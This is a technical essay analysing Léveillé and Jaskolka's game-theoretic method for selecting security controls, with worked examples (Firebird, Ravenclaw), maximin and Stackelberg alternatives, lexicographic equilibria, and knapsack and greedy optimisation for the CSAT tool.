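In their last example, Zhang and Malacaria consider a household choosing between three bundles of smart lights and thermostats. Like Firebird's analyst, they rate controls in words, but they give each control a range. In all three bundles, for example, a firewall is rated somewhere between Low and High. The budget is the most inconvenience the household will accept, and it varies from 2 to 8 units. Min-product beat the midpoint rule at every budget, by 7% to 19%.

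The average risk fell unevenly as the budget grew. Raising the budget from 3 units to 4 cut the average risk from 0.0271 to 0.0153, but raising it from 5 to 6 cut the risk only from 0.0135 to 0.0133. At 7 units the household could afford an intrusion detection system, which only one of the bundles offered. That bundle then became the best choice, and the risk fell to 0.0094.

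## Testing the choice against an attacker who responds

The tests so far have changed Firebird's ratings, costs and budget, but not its attacker. Each profile has a fixed list of targets, whichever combination of controls the department installs. A real attacker might try a few things, notice what the department has protected well, and go after something else.

### Whether the method solves a game

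Only the analyst makes choices in the method that Léveillé and Jaskolka call a two-person game. The method is therefore one-sided optimisation, in which the attacker affects the analyst's choice of controls but doesn't react to it.

The profile amounts to a fixed mixed strategy for the attacker. If an attacker objective contains several pairs, dividing the total effectiveness by the number of pairs gives the average protection against an attacker who picks one at random. Ranking the objectives is like assigning them very uneven probabilities, with almost all the weight on the top one.

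The probabilities don't have to be that uneven to give the same answer. Suppose the attacker in Scenario 4 targets the database's integrity with probability *q*, and otherwise picks the database's confidentiality or the interface's integrity with equal probability. The average protection is

- 0.9*q* + 0.934(1 − *q*) for Combo 4, and
- 0.95*q* + 0.911(1 − *q*) for Combo 5.

Combo 5 is better whenever *q* is above about 0.315. An analyst who thinks the attacker targets the database's integrity at least a third of the time can therefore choose Combo 5 without defending a strict ranking.

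A fixed profile is also hard to reconcile with Léveillé and Jaskolka's statement that the attacker will naturally prefer assets with weak protection. In Scenario 4, the attacker's first target is the database's integrity, which Combo 5 protects at 0.95, its highest score. An attacker who preferred weak protection would instead target the interface's integrity, which Combo 5 protects at 0.872.

### The authors' replies

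Léveillé and Jaskolka give three replies to this objection in their two papers. One is that playing the game as the attacker is unrealistic because only the analyst knows the game matrix. But an attacker can find a weak spot without seeing the matrix. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out that an attacker who observes the defence doesn't need to know the defender's payoffs to choose the best attack. Rass, König and Schauer (2022), in *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory*, study patient attackers who investigate an organisation before they strike. In their view, such attackers know a lot about the defender's systems, while the defender knows little about the attackers.

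Another reply is that the attacker profile already accounts for attacker behaviour. Léveillé and Jaskolka criticise other selection methods for reducing attackers to a series of possible attacks. A profile does make the analyst think about who would attack the system and what they would want, but it is still a forecast, like the attack probabilities in the methods Léveillé and Jaskolka criticise.

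They also advise replaying the game with other profiles. This is sensible, but it gives one recommendation per profile and no rule for choosing between them. Combo 5 wins three of Firebird's four scenarios, but that result mostly reflects the choice of scenarios.

Replaying becomes a better test if each new profile is the attacker's answer to the last choice:

1. The department chooses Combo 5. Its weakest pair, leaving availability aside, is the interface's integrity, so the analyst makes that the next profile.
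2. Combo 4 wins against this profile with 0.968. Its weakest pair is the interface's confidentiality, at 0.875.
3. Combos 4 and 5 tie against that profile at 0.875. If the department keeps Combo 4, the process stops. If it breaks the tie by cost, it returns to Combo 5 and the process starts again.

As future work, Léveillé and Jaskolka suggest giving an attacker the matrix and a "defender profile", a guess at which combinations the analyst is likely to choose. The attacker would then look for the pair that those combinations protect least. On Firebird's matrix, the answer hardly depends on the guess. Of the four pairs that face threats, the interface's confidentiality has the lowest average score both when all five combinations are equally likely (0.75) and when only Combos 4 and 5 are likely (0.875). An analyst looking for one more control should therefore start with those that protect the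 interface's confidentiality.

### Firebird as a zero-sum game

The analyst can also drop the profile and solve the matrix as an ordinary zero-sum game, in which the attacker may choose any column. With all six columns, the result is useless because every combination scores 0 for availability. The attacker picks an availability column, and the value of the game is 0. Every row guarantees 0, so every row is optimal, including the cheapest.

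The zeros appear because Firebird's threat model includes no availability threats. If the model is right, the attacker can't use those columns and the analyst should delete them. If it is wrong, the zeros are a real warning, and the analyst should add a backup control to the candidates and rebuild the matrix.

Without the availability columns, each combination's guarantee is its lowest remaining score.

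| Combination | Cost | Weakest pair | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combo 1 | 5 | Confidentiality of the database and of the interface | 0.5 |
| Combo 2 | 9 | Confidentiality of the database and of the interface | 0.75 |
| Combo 3 | 8 | Confidentiality of the interface | 0.75 |
| Combo 4 | 14 | Confidentiality of the interface | **0.875** |
| Combo 5 | 12 | Integrity of the interface | 0.872 |

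Combo 4 is the maximin choice. Its score of 0.875 for the interface's confidentiality is also a saddle point, because it is the lowest score in its row and no other combination scores higher in that column.

Combo 4 leads Combo 5 by only 0.003 and takes 2 more units of effort. The lead also depends on the value assigned to Low. If Low were worth 0.21 instead of 0.2, Combo 5 would score just over 0.875 for the interface's integrity. The two combinations would then have the same guarantee, and Combo 5 would be the better choice because it requires less effort. Installing all four controls would take 18 units and raise the guarantee to 0.938, a much larger improvement than moving from Combo 5 to Combo 4.

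Maximin is useful because the analyst doesn't have to predict anything about the attacker. Rass and colleagues also assume the worst case, because a defender could refine a guess about the attacker only by observing many incidents, which the defence is meant to prevent. The guarantee covers every column, so it holds even if the attacker's aims aren't exactly opposed to the department's.

Its weakness is that it treats a breach of any pair as equally bad. Suppose a breach of the database's confidentiality does *w* times as much damage as any other, so that the damage is *w* times the gap that the controls leave there. Combo 4 leaves a gap of 0.1, so its worst case is the larger of 0.1*w* and 0.125. Combo 5 leaves a gap of 0.05, so its worst case is the larger of 0.05*w* and 0.128. Combo 5 is therefore safer when *w* is above 1.28, which is a modest assumption for a system that stores government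 transactions.

### What a mixture of installed controls could mean

Choosing at random between Combos 4 and 5 can also guarantee an average of 0.875. Let *p* be the probability of Combo 4. The interface's confidentiality scores 0.875 either way, and both database pairs average at least 0.9. The interface's integrity averages

0.968*p* + 0.872(1 − *p*) = 0.872 + 0.096*p*,

which reaches 0.875 when *p* = 0.003 / 0.096 = 1/32. Any mixture that gives Combo 4 at least one chance in 32 is therefore as good as Combo 4 alone by the maximin rule. None is better, because no combination scores more than 0.875 for the interface's confidentiality.

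*Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) defines equilibrium strategies that can settle such ties. Among the strategies with the best lowest score, the player looks for the best second-lowest score, then the best third-lowest, and so on. "Lexicographic" here means working upwards from the weakest pair, not following an analyst's ranking of goals. For Firebird this gives *p* = 0.53, where the three other pairs all average 0.923. The rule also works for the availability columns, where every row has the same two zeros, so the comparison moves on to the third-lowest score. If the department must choose a single combination, Combo 4 wins on that score, 0.875 to 0.872.

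It is less clear how a department would use a probability of 0.53. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* (2022) notes that researchers disagree on how to interpret mixed strategies in security, and proposes treating them as a way to divide resources. Other researchers treat the probabilities as shares of devices, with some machines running one set of controls and the rest another, but neither interpretation suits Firebird's single database.

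The department could hold a lottery before buying anything. Under the cheapest mixture that guarantees 0.875, it would install Combo 4 with probability 1/32 and Combo 5 otherwise. But if the lottery picked Combo 5, an attacker who found out would face 0.872, not 0.875. Alternating between the two combinations over time makes no more sense, because the department would have to own all four controls and would then do better to run them all at once.

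Randomising suits defences that someone has to repeat. Rass and colleagues treat permanent precautions, such as firewalls and access controls, as a single decision under uncertainty. They use a matrix game when a defence's effects wear off, as with security training, or when staff can't check every machine at once. By that division, choosing Firebird's controls is mostly a decision problem, so Léveillé and Jaskolka's one-sided rule is more suitable than one would expect for something called a "game".

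An average is also a weak guarantee when the department chooses only once. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* uses the disappointment rate, the probability of doing worse than the average. In its example, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy does worse than the average 56% of the time. In the customer-list game, the firm's best mixture guarantees an average of 0.6, but no cell of the table contains 0.6. If both sides play their equilibrium mixtures, the firm gets 0.3 or 0.4 half the time.

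### Guarding the weakest pair within an objective

An analyst who wants to keep the profile can still borrow from maximin by taking the lowest score within an attacker objective, instead of the sum that Léveillé and Jaskolka use. The rest of the selection rule would stay the same.

Suppose an objective has two pairs. One combination scores 0.95 on the first pair and 0.40 on the second, and another scores 0.65 on both. The first combination has the higher total, 1.35 compared with 1.30. But an attacker who can choose between the pairs would pick the one that scores 0.40, so the second combination is safer.

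For Firebird, the change affects only Scenario 2, where the attacker may target anything. With availability left out, Combo 4 wins by 0.875 to 0.872 instead of losing by 3.643 to 3.647. In Scenario 1, Combos 4 and 5 tie at 0.875 and Combo 5 wins because it is cheaper. Scenarios 3 and 4 keep their published winners. The analyst has to delete the availability columns before using the minimum in Scenario 2. Otherwise, all five combinations tie at 0 and the department buys Combo 1 because it is the cheapest.

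The right rule depends on what "equally likely to target" means. The minimum fits better if the analyst thinks the attacker wants the pairs equally but will attack whichever is easiest. The sum fits better if the attacker will pick one without knowing how well it is protected, or will attack all of them.

### An attacker who sees the defence first

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before replying. Control selection fits this model because the department installs its controls before attackers arrive. If the attacker can see which combination is in place, the department can count on only the lowest score in each row, so its best choice is the row whose lowest score is highest. For Firebird, that is again Combo 4.

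Korzhyk and colleagues explain that the Nash, maximin and Stackelberg solutions agree in finite two-person zero-sum games. This applies when the leader may commit to a mixture and the follower sees the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If the follower also sees the outcome, the leader can lose a lot. In the customer-list game, for example, the firm's guarantee falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Firebird loses nothing because its saddle point is a single combination, so the department could announce that it uses Combo 4 and still have its 0.875.

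Being observed can even help a defender when the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed. Korzhyk and colleagues give this example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

| | Follower plays *c* | Follower plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays *a* | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays *b* | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and follower move at the same time, the leader plays *a*, which gives it 1 more than *b* whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is *c*, so the leader gets 1. But if the leader visibly commits to playing *a* and *b* half the time each, the follower averages 0.5 from either reply. The usual convention is that the follower breaks this tie in the leader's favor, here by playing *d*, and the leader averages 2.5. The result barely depends on this convention, because playing *b* slightly more often would make the follower strictly prefer *d*.

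Security is often mixed in this way. Korzhyk and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker may care about an attack's cost or propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. Firebird's matrix doesn't include these factors, so it can't show whether a visible control would deter someone from attacking at all.

Some attackers also probably don't study the defences before they act. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that watching a target can be expensive and some defences, such as undercover officers, are hard to see. In Firebird, an outsider can test input validation by typing nonsense into a form but can't easily see which permissions each employee has. An employee can find out both. Two of Firebird's five threats come from employees, so its analyst should assume that some attackers know the controls well.

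Korzhyk and colleagues studied whether a defender who is unsure about surveillance has to choose between a Stackelberg strategy, which assumes the attacker is watching, and a Nash strategy, which assumes the attacker isn't. In their security games, guards or patrols either cover a target or don't, and the payoffs need not be zero-sum. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can use it in either case. Even when this condition failed, exceptions were extremely rare in their experiments, but they became fairly common once the attacker could hit several targets.

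The number of targets matters for Firebird too. Léveillé and Jaskolka allow an attacker to violate several security objectives, on one asset or many. Suppose the attacker sees the installed combination of controls and attacks its weakest pairs, and the department's result is the sum of its scores on those pairs.

| Pairs the attacker can hit | Combo 4 | Combo 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.875** | 0.872 |
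| 2 | **1.775** | 1.747 |
| 3 | 2.675 | **2.697** |
| 4 | 3.643 | **3.647** |

Combo 4 is better against an attacker who can complete one or two pairs, and Combo 5 is better against one who can complete three or four. The top row is the maximin rule, and the bottom row is Scenario 2's sum without its zeros. An analyst who can't choose between the minimum and the sum could estimate how many pairs an attacker would complete before being detected.

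### When both sides rank several goals

Maximin compares single numbers, whereas an attacker profile can rank several objectives. A game in which both players have ranked objectives may have no equilibrium, so the two can't always be combined by looking for one.

*On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* demonstrates this with a small abstract example. To make it concrete, suppose the defender can block an attack, contain it or fail to stop it. The defender chooses a row and wants first to maximize the probability of blocking and then, if that is tied, the probability of containment. The attacker chooses a column and wants to minimize the same probabilities, in the same order of priority. Each cell gives the probabilities of blocking, containment and failure.

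| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
| Row 2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |

With blocking alone, the defender wants to match the attacker's column and the attacker wants to avoid a match, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose each option with equal probability. The average result is (0.3, 0.2, 0.5).

If the attacker keeps to this mixture and the defender always plays row 1, the probability of blocking is still (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3. Containment rises to (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25, and failure falls to (0.3 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.45. (The paper prints 0.35 for failure, but the three probabilities must add up to 1.) The defender gains on the second goal and loses nothing on the first, so the equal mixture isn't an equilibrium once the second goal counts. The attacker can gain in a similar way, because always playing column 1 lowers containment to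 0.15.

No other pair of strategies can be an equilibrium either. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) proves that any equilibrium of a game with ranked goals must also be an equilibrium for the top goal alone. Otherwise a player could gain on the top goal by switching strategies, and under a strict ranking that gain outweighs any loss on the lower goals. Here the top goal has only one equilibrium, and we have just seen that it is not an equilibrium of the ranked game.

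In this example, each player's mixture leaves the other indifferent between two choices on the top goal, but a second goal gives a reason to prefer one of them, so the mixtures are not an equilibrium. Nash's theorem doesn't guarantee an equilibrium here because it requires payoffs that a continuous function can represent, and a strict ranking of goals generally has no such function.

### The lexicographic Nash equilibrium

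*On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* proposes a weaker kind of equilibrium for these games. Each goal has its own payoff matrix, and the matrices are ordered by importance and share the same rows and columns. A pair of strategies is a lexicographic Nash equilibrium if, whenever a player could gain on some goal by changing strategy alone, the opponent has a reply that makes that player worse off on a more important goal.

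The strategies can qualify even if a player could gain on a lower goal by deviating, as long as the opponent can respond by making that player worse off on a more important goal. No goal is more important than the top one, so the strategies qualify only if neither player can gain on it. In the example, a defender who always plays row 1 gains 0.05 on containment, but the attacker can then switch to column 2, which cuts the probability of blocking from 0.3 to 0.1. The equal mixture therefore qualifies.

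The paper argues that the defender would give up the deviation after seeing how the attacker reacts when they play again. But Léveillé and Jaskolka's game is played only once, so there is no later round in which the attacker could punish the deviation. A better reason for the defender to keep to the equal mixture is that it secures a blocking probability of 0.3 whatever the attacker does, which playing row 1 alone doesn't.

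### Solving for one goal at a time

The same paper gives a procedure for finding such strategies, using one linear program per goal. From the defender's side, it works like this:

1. Find the mixture of rows with the highest guarantee on the most important goal. Call that guarantee *v*₁.
2. Find the mixture with the highest guarantee on the next goal, *v*₂, considering only mixtures that still guarantee *v*₁ on the first.
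3. Continue down the list, adding one such condition for every goal already dealt with. Stop when only one mixture is left or the goals run out.

In the example, if the defender plays row 1 with probability *p*, the probability of blocking is 0.1 + 0.4*p* against column 1 and 0.5 − 0.4*p* against column 2. The lower of the two is highest at *p* = 0.5, so *v*₁ = 0.3. Only this mixture remains, and it contains the attack with probability 0.15 against column 1 and 0.25 against column 2, so the second guarantee is 0.15. A third program would return 0.45 for failure, which is only what remains after blocking and containment.

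An analyst could adapt the procedure to an attacker profile by counting only the columns in the current attacker objective. In the reversed version of Scenario 4, the attacker first targets the database's confidentiality and the interface's integrity, then the database's integrity. On the first objective, Combo 4 alone guarantees 0.9 and Combo 5 alone guarantees 0.872. Choosing Combo 4 with 53% probability and Combo 5 otherwise guarantees an average of 0.923, because each combination is strong where the other is weaker. This leaves nothing to choose in the second program, and the database's integrity also averages 0.923.

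If the department must install a single combination, the procedure selects Combo 4. Without mixtures, the procedure is Léveillé and Jaskolka's selection rule with the minimum in place of the sum, so an analyst could use it on the existing game matrix without linear programming.

The result guarantees the highest possible minimum on the top goal, then the highest minimum on each later goal that can be reached without lowering the minimum on an earlier one. These minimums hold against any mixture of the listed attacks, whatever the attacker's motives. They don't cover attacks left out of the matrix.

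The floors on later goals can be low. In the example, always playing row 1 would guarantee 0.2 for containment instead of 0.15, but only 0.1 for blocking instead of 0.3. Most people would accept the lower containment floor for that gain on blocking, but the procedure would give the same result if the gain were tiny. Rass and colleagues add that when one player deviates and the other punishes it on an important goal, this can make gains possible on a less important one. The floors are therefore not a prediction of where both players will settle.

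Simpler methods of calculation, such as fictitious play, don't work reliably here. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to what the other has done so far. The players' average behaviour approaches an equilibrium in ordinary zero-sum games, but with ranked goals it may never settle, or it may settle on something that isn't an equilibrium. HyRiM, a free software package for these games, now uses the linear programs instead. Its documentation, *mgss {HyRiM}* by Koenig and Rass, says the old settings for accuracy and the number of iterations became useless and were removed. It traces the approach through papers from 2020, 2021 and 2022.

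Strict rankings suit some problems better than others. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* gives the example of an industrial robot, which must above all avoid injuring its human co-workers, with cost and correct operation ranked lower. *Strategic monitor placement against malicious flows* (De Nittis and Gatti, 2020) studies a defender who places monitors in a network and cares most about the integrity of certain targets. The paper's exact algorithm can take exponential time, but with optimisations it works efficiently on networks of 10,000 nodes.

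*Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2023) studies zero-sum games in which the players take turns and chance plays a part. Taking turns removes the difficulty in the two-by-two example, at least when each side has a finite list of options and moves once. The attacker sees the installed controls and picks the best target under their own ranking. The analyst can work out that reply for each combination of controls, then choose the combination with the best result under the department's ranking. At least one combination is always best or tied for best, so the analyst doesn't need a mixture or a new kind of equilibrium.

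## Running the method on a large control catalogue

Firebird has only four candidate controls and five valid combinations, so an analyst can work out every score by hand. Léveillé and Jaskolka's fictional military system, Ravenclaw, has 47 candidates. They used their software, the Control Selection Assistant Tool (CSAT), to solve the selection problem for Ravenclaw.

### Too many combinations to list

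Ravenclaw's 39 optional controls allow up to 2^39 combinations, or about 550 billion. A computer that checked a million per second would need more than six days to check them all, and with 50 optional controls it would need nearly 36 years.

Only seven of Ravenclaw's 17 dependencies require a control that is itself optional, and the dependencies still leave about 91 billion combinations. The budget rules out many of these, but the software must find the good ones without listing them all. Léveillé and Jaskolka report that two earlier selection tools try every combination, which works only for short lists of controls.

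### How CSAT works

The analyst enters the controls in an Excel spreadsheet, with one row per control. The columns hold each control's cost, whether it is mandatory, which other controls it depends on, and its rating for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each asset. The analyst uploads the file in a web browser, then enters the budget and the attacker's ranked objectives.

CSAT first finds candidate combinations that do well on the first attacker objective. It then applies the selection rule only to these candidates, using cost to break ties.

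When some cells have several ratings, CSAT repeats the search for each case, meaning each possible combination of ratings. The sample spreadsheet in the 2026 paper has only seven controls, but three of its cells have two ratings and one has three, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 cases. The report groups cases with the same answer, so the analyst can see which doubtful ratings affect the answer.

CSAT accepts only five labels, from None to Very High, and gives each a fixed value. To try a different value, such as 0.1 instead of 0.2 for Low, an analyst has to change the code, which is public.

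### The knapsack problem

Finding the candidates is a version of the knapsack problem. In the standard version, a hiker has a bag with a weight limit and a list of items, each with a weight and a value, and wants to pack the most valuable set that fits. Here, a control's cost is its weight and its effectiveness is its value. Control selection is harder because what a control adds depends on which others have already been selected, and some controls can't be used without others.

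The knapsack problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Carleton University says that Léveillé and Jaskolka proved their algorithm works and that it takes O(n) time in special cases, meaning its running time grows in proportion to the size of the input. The 2026 paper repeats the claim but doesn't define the special cases or set out the algorithm step by step, and refers readers to the separate paper on the tool. Some cases are obviously easy. If the budget covers every control, for example, adding up the costs once is enough. The claim therefore shows little about how long CSAT will take on a difficult problem, and the running times for Ravenclaw are better evidence.

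### Ravenclaw

Ravenclaw's sensors collect information on a battlefield and send it by satellite to a processing system, which stores it in a database. Intelligence officers read the data, write reports and send commands to drones. The system has seven assets: the sensors, drones, database, processing system and satellite channel, plus one interface for the sensors and another for the analysts. Each asset has three security objectives, so the game matrix has 21 columns.

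Installing all 47 controls would cost $1.96 million, but the budget is $950,000. The eight mandatory controls cost $270,000, which leaves $680,000 for the 39 optional ones. Léveillé and Jaskolka ran CSAT for two attacker profiles.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First attacker objective | All three security objectives of both interfaces | Integrity and availability of the sensors, drones, satellite channel and both interfaces |
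| Second attacker objective | All three for the processing system | None |
| Third attacker objective | All three for the database | None |
| Optional controls chosen | 22 | 21 |
| Cost | $940,000 | $930,000 or $940,000 |
| Running time | 10.659 seconds | 16 minutes 44 seconds |

In Scenario 1, the same combination won whichever of the doubtful ratings CSAT used. It contains no physical controls, which makes sense because this attacker isn't interested in the sensors or drones. In Scenario 2, the winning combinations include physical access control, which protects the sensors from being smashed.

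Scenario 2 took about 94 times as long as Scenario 1 with the same controls and budget, so the number of optional controls is a poor guide to run time.

### Two answers that differ by one control

In Scenario 2's eight cases, the best choice depends on how audit generation (AU-12) rates for the integrity of the analyst interface. In the four cases where it rates High, the best choice is Combo2.1, which includes AU-12. In the four where it rates Medium, the best choice is Combo2.2, which has adaptive authentication (IA-10) instead. The two combinations share their other 28 controls.

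Léveillé and Jaskolka consider both combinations adequate, since either control can help detect unauthorised changes. But Ravenclaw's rules don't make audit review depend on audit generation. As a result, Combo2.2 includes staff to review audit records but neither audit generation nor session audit (AU-14), so the reviewers may have nothing to read.

Combo2.1 is the safer purchase because it includes audit generation and costs $10,000 less. Having both AU-12 and IA-10 would cost $970,000, so with an extra $20,000 in the budget there would be no need to choose between them.

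Combo2.1 leaves $20,000 unspent, which is exactly the price of input validation (SI-10). If SI-10 had helped any of the targeted pairs even slightly, adding it would have raised the total. So if CSAT found the best combination, the analyst must have rated SI-10 None for the integrity of both interfaces. Firebird's analyst rated the same control High for the integrity of the user interface. The two systems may differ that much, but the rating is worth checking before signing off the plan.

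### Scores that crowd near 1

The method multiplies the gaps that controls leave, so a long list of controls pushes almost every score close to 1. The 2026 paper prints the sensors' scores for two combinations that it describes as randomly selected, but the first has the same controls as Combo2.1.

| | Cost | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combo2.1 | $930,000 | 0.996 | 0.99999 | 0.920 |
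| The other sample | $930,000 | 0.996 | 0.99974 | 0.2 |

The two combinations have almost identical integrity scores but quite different protection. Combo2.1 has physical access control, protection for the wireless link and checks on the sensors' software, and the other combination has none of these. By the published ratings, Combo2.1 leaves a gap of about 13 in a million, compared with 256 in a million for the other. An attack on the sensors' integrity is therefore 20 times as likely to succeed against the second combination, by the method's own arithmetic. This difference would be much easier to see if a report listed the gaps rather than the scores.

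Neither gap is believable as a forecast. A gap of 13 in a million depends on 14 controls failing independently. If there were a 1% chance of something defeating all of them at once, such as a stolen administrator account, both scores would fall to about 0.99.

When scores are added, differences this small rarely matter. In Scenario 2, Combo2.1's lead of 0.72 on the sensors' availability counts about 3,000 times as much as its lead on their integrity. But when an attacker objective contains a single pair, the method can spend most of the budget on a tiny difference.

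Suppose the attacker's first objective is the sensors' integrity alone. The eight mandatory controls already score 0.92 for it. Adding user authentication with its policy, software integrity checks and a limit on failed logins would raise the score to 0.9992 and bring the total cost to $380,000. Under the strict ranking, the defender must then keep buying controls for this objective as long as any affordable one raises the score, whereas most people would spend the rest of the budget on other assets. The defender would buy another twelve controls for at least $490,000, raising the score by about 0.0008 and leaving at most $80,000 for all the later objectives together.

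The same thing may explain why Scenario 2 has two answers. AU-12 contributes its rating times the gap the other controls leave, so changing it from Medium to High multiplies its contribution by 1.6. But if the gap for the analyst interface is as small as the one for the sensors, the change adds about 0.000004 to a total that can reach 10. An organisation shouldn't decide how to spend $30,000 or $40,000 based on a difference that small.

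### How far the tool scales

Léveillé and Jaskolka put CSAT's upper limit at 50 optional controls, which take about an hour to process. This assumes what they call typical usage, a balanced mix of controls with different costs and ratings. They consider an hour acceptable because nobody needs the result in real time, and they note that 50 controls are about 17% of the ITSG-33 catalogue.

An hour is a short wait for a decision worth nearly a million dollars, but the full analysis may take longer. If the hour covers only one set of ratings, ten doubtful cells with two possible ratings each would produce 1,024 cases, which would take about six weeks at an hour each.

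The limit also conflicts with the advice to include any control that might help. An analyst with 70 plausible candidates has to discard 20 by judgement before the method can compare them. Marking some near-certain choices as mandatory may be better, since each one halves the number of possible combinations. The analyst could choose controls that the method selected in every earlier run, such as user authentication, which it selected in both Ravenclaw scenarios.

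Firebird and Ravenclaw are both fictional, and neither paper reports a trial in a real organisation. Nobody yet knows whether analysts would agree on several hundred ratings, or whether the controls the method chooses would stop more attacks than those an experienced analyst would choose.

### A single target is an ordinary knapsack

An analyst could also use general-purpose optimisation software, and in the simplest case this is easy. When an attacker objective contains one pair, the best combination is the one with the smallest product of gaps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If each control has the weight

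*w* = −ln(1 − *e*),

where *e* is its effectiveness, then the combination with the highest total weight also has the highest score. The five labels become:

| Label | Effectiveness | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| High | 0.8 | 1.61 |
| Very High | 0.9 | 2.30 |

For example, two Medium controls have a total weight of 1.39, so they rank just below one High control, as they do under the original formula. A rating of 1 would have infinite weight, which is another reason to avoid it.

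The weights add up, so this is the hiker's problem again. Dynamic programming, a standard method, solves it by adding one control to the list at a time and working out the best total for every possible budget. For each new control and each budget, it compares leaving the control out, which keeps the previous best total, with buying it, which adds its weight to the best total for the money that remains. Every cost in Ravenclaw is a multiple of $10,000, so the $680,000 for optional controls is 68 steps. With 39 controls, the calculation takes fewer than 3,000 comparisons instead of 550 billion.

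The running time grows with the number of budget steps, so quoting costs to the nearest cent would make the calculation far slower. This simple version also ignores dependencies between controls, which integer programming software can include as extra conditions. The software represents each control by a variable *x* that is 1 if the organisation buys the control and 0 if it doesn't. The rule that physical access control requires a physical protection policy then becomes *x*(PE-3) ≤ *x*(PE-1).

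### Several targets have diminishing returns

Logarithms don't help when an attacker objective contains several pairs, because the method adds up the scores and the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into separate parts. But another useful property, called submodularity, still holds for these sums. It means that the amount a control adds to any one pair never increases as the combination grows.

Submodularity makes a simple greedy method work fairly well. The method repeatedly buys the affordable control that adds the most per dollar, until nothing else fits. If all controls cost the same, the result is at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible total. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) traces this bound to Nemhauser and colleagues in 1978.

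The guarantee does not hold when controls have different costs. Suppose $100,000 is left, and the options are a $10,000 control that adds 0.02 and a $100,000 control that adds 0.19. The cheaper control adds slightly more per dollar, so the greedy method buys it and can no longer afford the other. It achieves about a tenth of the possible gain, and it would do worse in a more extreme example.

One remedy is to compare the greedy result with the best single item and keep the better of the two. *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) reports that the first two papers to state a guarantee for this method had flawed proofs. The exact guarantee was not known until November 2026, when Baliga, Xie and Byju proved in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β★≈0.42944* that the method always reaches at least 42.9% of the best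 total and that no higher figure holds in every case. In the worst case, many cheap items use up the budget and leave no room for either of two large ones.

Other versions use more computation to get a better guarantee. Yaroslavtsev, Zhou and Avdiukhin (2019), in *"Bring Your Own Greedy"+Max*, reach 50% by checking after each purchase which single extra item would improve the set most, and keeping the best result found. Sviridenko's 2004 method, described in *Constrained Non-Monotone Submodular Maximization* (2010), restores the 63% guarantee by starting from every possible set of up to three items and completing each one greedily. For Ravenclaw's 39 optional controls, that means 9,920 starting sets, which a computer can work through quickly.

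Baliga and colleagues also advise that when the best item doesn't fit, the program should skip it and try the next one, because stopping there lowers the guarantee from 42.9% to 35.8%. The plain greedy method does better when every item is small compared with the budget. Ravenclaw's most expensive optional control is security awareness training, at $200,000 of the available $680,000. With a largest item of that size, their formula would guarantee about 51% if there were no dependencies.

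### What dependencies do to the guarantees

These results assume that any set that fits the budget is allowed, so removing an item from an allowed set leaves another allowed set. Dependencies between controls break this assumption. For example, removing least privilege from Firebird's Combo 4 leaves access enforcement without the control it needs. *The Knapsack Problem with Neighbour Constraints* (2009), which studies items that require other items, notes that, for this reason, earlier work on submodular functions doesn't cover such problems.

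The greedy method can fail badly as a result. Ravenclaw's physical protection policy (PE-1) costs $10,000 and rates None for all three of the sensors' security objectives. If the attacker targets only the sensors, the policy adds nothing by itself, so the greedy method never buys it. It therefore never buys physical access control (PE-3) either, which requires the policy and rates High for the sensors' availability.

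The program could offer the two controls as a package for $60,000. But monitoring physical access (PE-6) needs the same policy and would come in a $90,000 package. The package prices add up to $150,000, but the organisation pays for the policy only once, so buying both costs $140,000. The program therefore has to recalculate package prices after every purchase, and the guarantees above don't cover that version either.

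### Solving for ranked objectives

Even a good approximation may not suit a ranked attacker profile. In Firebird's Scenario 3, the greedy method picks least privilege and then information flow enforcement, which gives Combo 5. Combo 5 is optimal for the first objective, but Combo 4 ties with it there and does better on the second. The greedy method returns only one combination, so it does not detect the tie.

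An exact solver avoids this by handling one objective at a time. It turns each result into a condition on the next round, as the linear programs for ranked goals do, so it never has to list the ties. In Scenario 3, the second round considers only combinations that still reach 0.875 for the interface's confidentiality, and finds Combo 4.

If an objective contains several pairs, the solver can use branch and bound. It builds combinations one control at a time and keeps the best complete one found so far. Before extending a partial combination, it calculates the score with every remaining control added, ignoring the budget. If that score is no higher than the best found so far, no affordable extension can beat it, and the solver discards them all at once. Branch and bound handles dependencies and always finds the best answer, but it isn't guaranteed to be quick.

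Computer arithmetic is slightly inexact, so the condition for each later round needs a small tolerance. Otherwise, a true tie might look like a loss in the fifteenth decimal place. The analyst can also set a larger tolerance on purpose. For an attacker who targets the sensors' integrity first, a tolerance of 0.001 would let the solver accept the $380,000 plan, which scores 0.9992. That would leave $570,000 for the later objectives instead of $80,000.

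## Other game-theoretic ways to select controls

Panaousis, Fielder and colleagues (2014) used games to choose controls in *Cybersecurity Games and Investments*, and Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2016) compared three versions of the idea in *Decision support approaches for cyber security investment*. Léveillé and Jaskolka were therefore mistaken when they wrote in 2024 that "game theory has yet to be utilized for security control selection".

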